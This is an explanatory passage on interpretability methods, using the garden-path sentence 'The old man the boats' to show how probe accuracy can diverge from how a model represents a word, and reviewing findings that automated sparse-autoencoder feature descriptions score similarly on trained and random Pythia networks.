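In the grammatical sentence "The old man the boats," *the old* means old people and *man* is a verb meaning to crew. Readers tend to take "the old man" as a single phrase at first and then can't find a verb. If a model makes the same mistake, a probe that outputs "noun" for *man* correctly identifies how the model represents the word, even though the label is wrong for the sentence.

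The gold label is "verb", so there are four possible cases:

| How the model treats *man* | Probe's output | Scored as | Matches the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | Noun | Wrong | Yes |
| Noun | Verb | Right | No |
| Verb | Verb | Right | Yes |
| Verb | Noun | Wrong | No |

Accuracy depends only on the probe's output and the gold label, so it can't distinguish the first case from the fourth, or the second from the third. This would be true even if every gold label were correct.

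Training also pushes the probe to output the correct label even when the model treats the word as the wrong part of speech. BERT's vector for *man* can reflect that the next word is *the*, and a flexible probe might use that clue to output "verb" even if BERT doesn't use it that way. If a model treats 96 per cent of words correctly, a probe that matched the model on every word would also score 96 per cent. A probe that scores 98 per cent must therefore differ from the model on at least 2 per cent of words.

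Harding's measure of the information in a single vector avoids this problem because it depends on how certain the probe is, not on whether the probe is right. If the probe gives "noun" a probability of 99 per cent, the measure is close to its maximum. But the probe's confidence doesn't show that the model treats the word as a noun. To show that, a researcher needs evidence from the model's own predictions.

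One way to get it is to compare what the model predicts after three similar beginnings:

| Beginning | What can naturally follow |
|---|---|
| The old sailor the boats | A verb such as *carried*, as in "The old sailor the boats carried was ill" |
| The old operate the boats | A full stop, or a phrase such as *every summer* |
| The old man the boats | Either, depending on whether *man* is a noun or a verb |

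If the model gives a full stop about as little probability after the third beginning as after the first, it is probably treating *man* as a noun. If the probability is closer to its value after the second, the model is probably treating *man* as a verb. A model may have memorised this well-known sentence, so a researcher should also try less familiar ones, such as "The old ship the crates".

From a large set of sentences, a researcher could pick out those where the model's continuations suggest one tag for a word and the gold label is another. On these sentences, a probe that captures how the model treats the word will output the first tag, while a probe that corrects the model will output the gold label. Ordinary accuracy is measured against the gold label, so the second probe will score higher even though it misrepresents how the model treats the word.

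The continuations show how the model treats the sentence but not which vector is responsible. Harding's third test could help identify it. The researcher would shift the vector for *man* until the probes move towards "verb", while keeping their outputs for other properties steady. If a full stop then became more likely after *boats*, and a random change of the same size had no such effect, the original vector probably misrepresented *man* as a noun.

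It is less clear that "noun" is a mistake for a decoder, which computes the vector for *man* before it processes *the boats*. Given only "The old man", "noun" is by far the better guess, even though it is wrong for the whole sentence. Whether the vector misrepresents the word therefore depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* objects to this kind of relativity, but it seems unavoidable here. The gold label is based on the whole sentence, so a decoder can be marked wrong at *man* without having made an error.

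### Features that researchers name afterwards

Researchers can avoid choosing a tagset in advance by training a sparse autoencoder, which finds features in a model's vectors without labels. They then look at the texts in which each feature is most active and name it accordingly, for example "plural nouns". They still draw these names from categories they already know.

Because an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model describe them and then measure how well the descriptions fit. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good scores show that a model has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described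 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores were near 0.5 only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, so nothing in the input identified the word. By several standard measures, the autoencoders also reconstructed the random networks' vectors about as well as the trained network's.

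A likely explanation is that a random network preserves much of its input's structure. Suppose a word's vector is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and D assigns each feature a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active but have new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that random networks with nonlinear steps can also roughly preserve this structure, and that random networks may make the input look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

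Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over distinct tokens. A feature that is active only on *dog* has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different nouns has 3 bits. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer. A description like "active on the word *dog*" is easy to write and easy to check, so it can score as well as a description of a real grammatical category.

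Some experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores separated the two well in one-layer transformers, and they also found a wider gap themselves in the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from ones with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a word such as *serendipitous* is both rare and tied to a concept, so even the raw input has sparse, meaningful structure. They claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find anything in trained models beyond what they find in random ones.

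A first check on a feature named "nouns" is whether it responds to many nouns, including ones that weren't used to name it, and whether it distinguishes "the drink" from "to drink". Even if it does, scoring the name can have the same problem as using gold labels, because both can reflect the correct parse of a sentence rather than the parse used by the model under study. Suppose the feature is active on *man* in "The old man the boats", where *man* is a verb. If the language model that scores the name parses the sentence correctly, it will count this activity against the name. But if the model under study continues the sentence as though *man* were a noun, the activity is evidence for the name.
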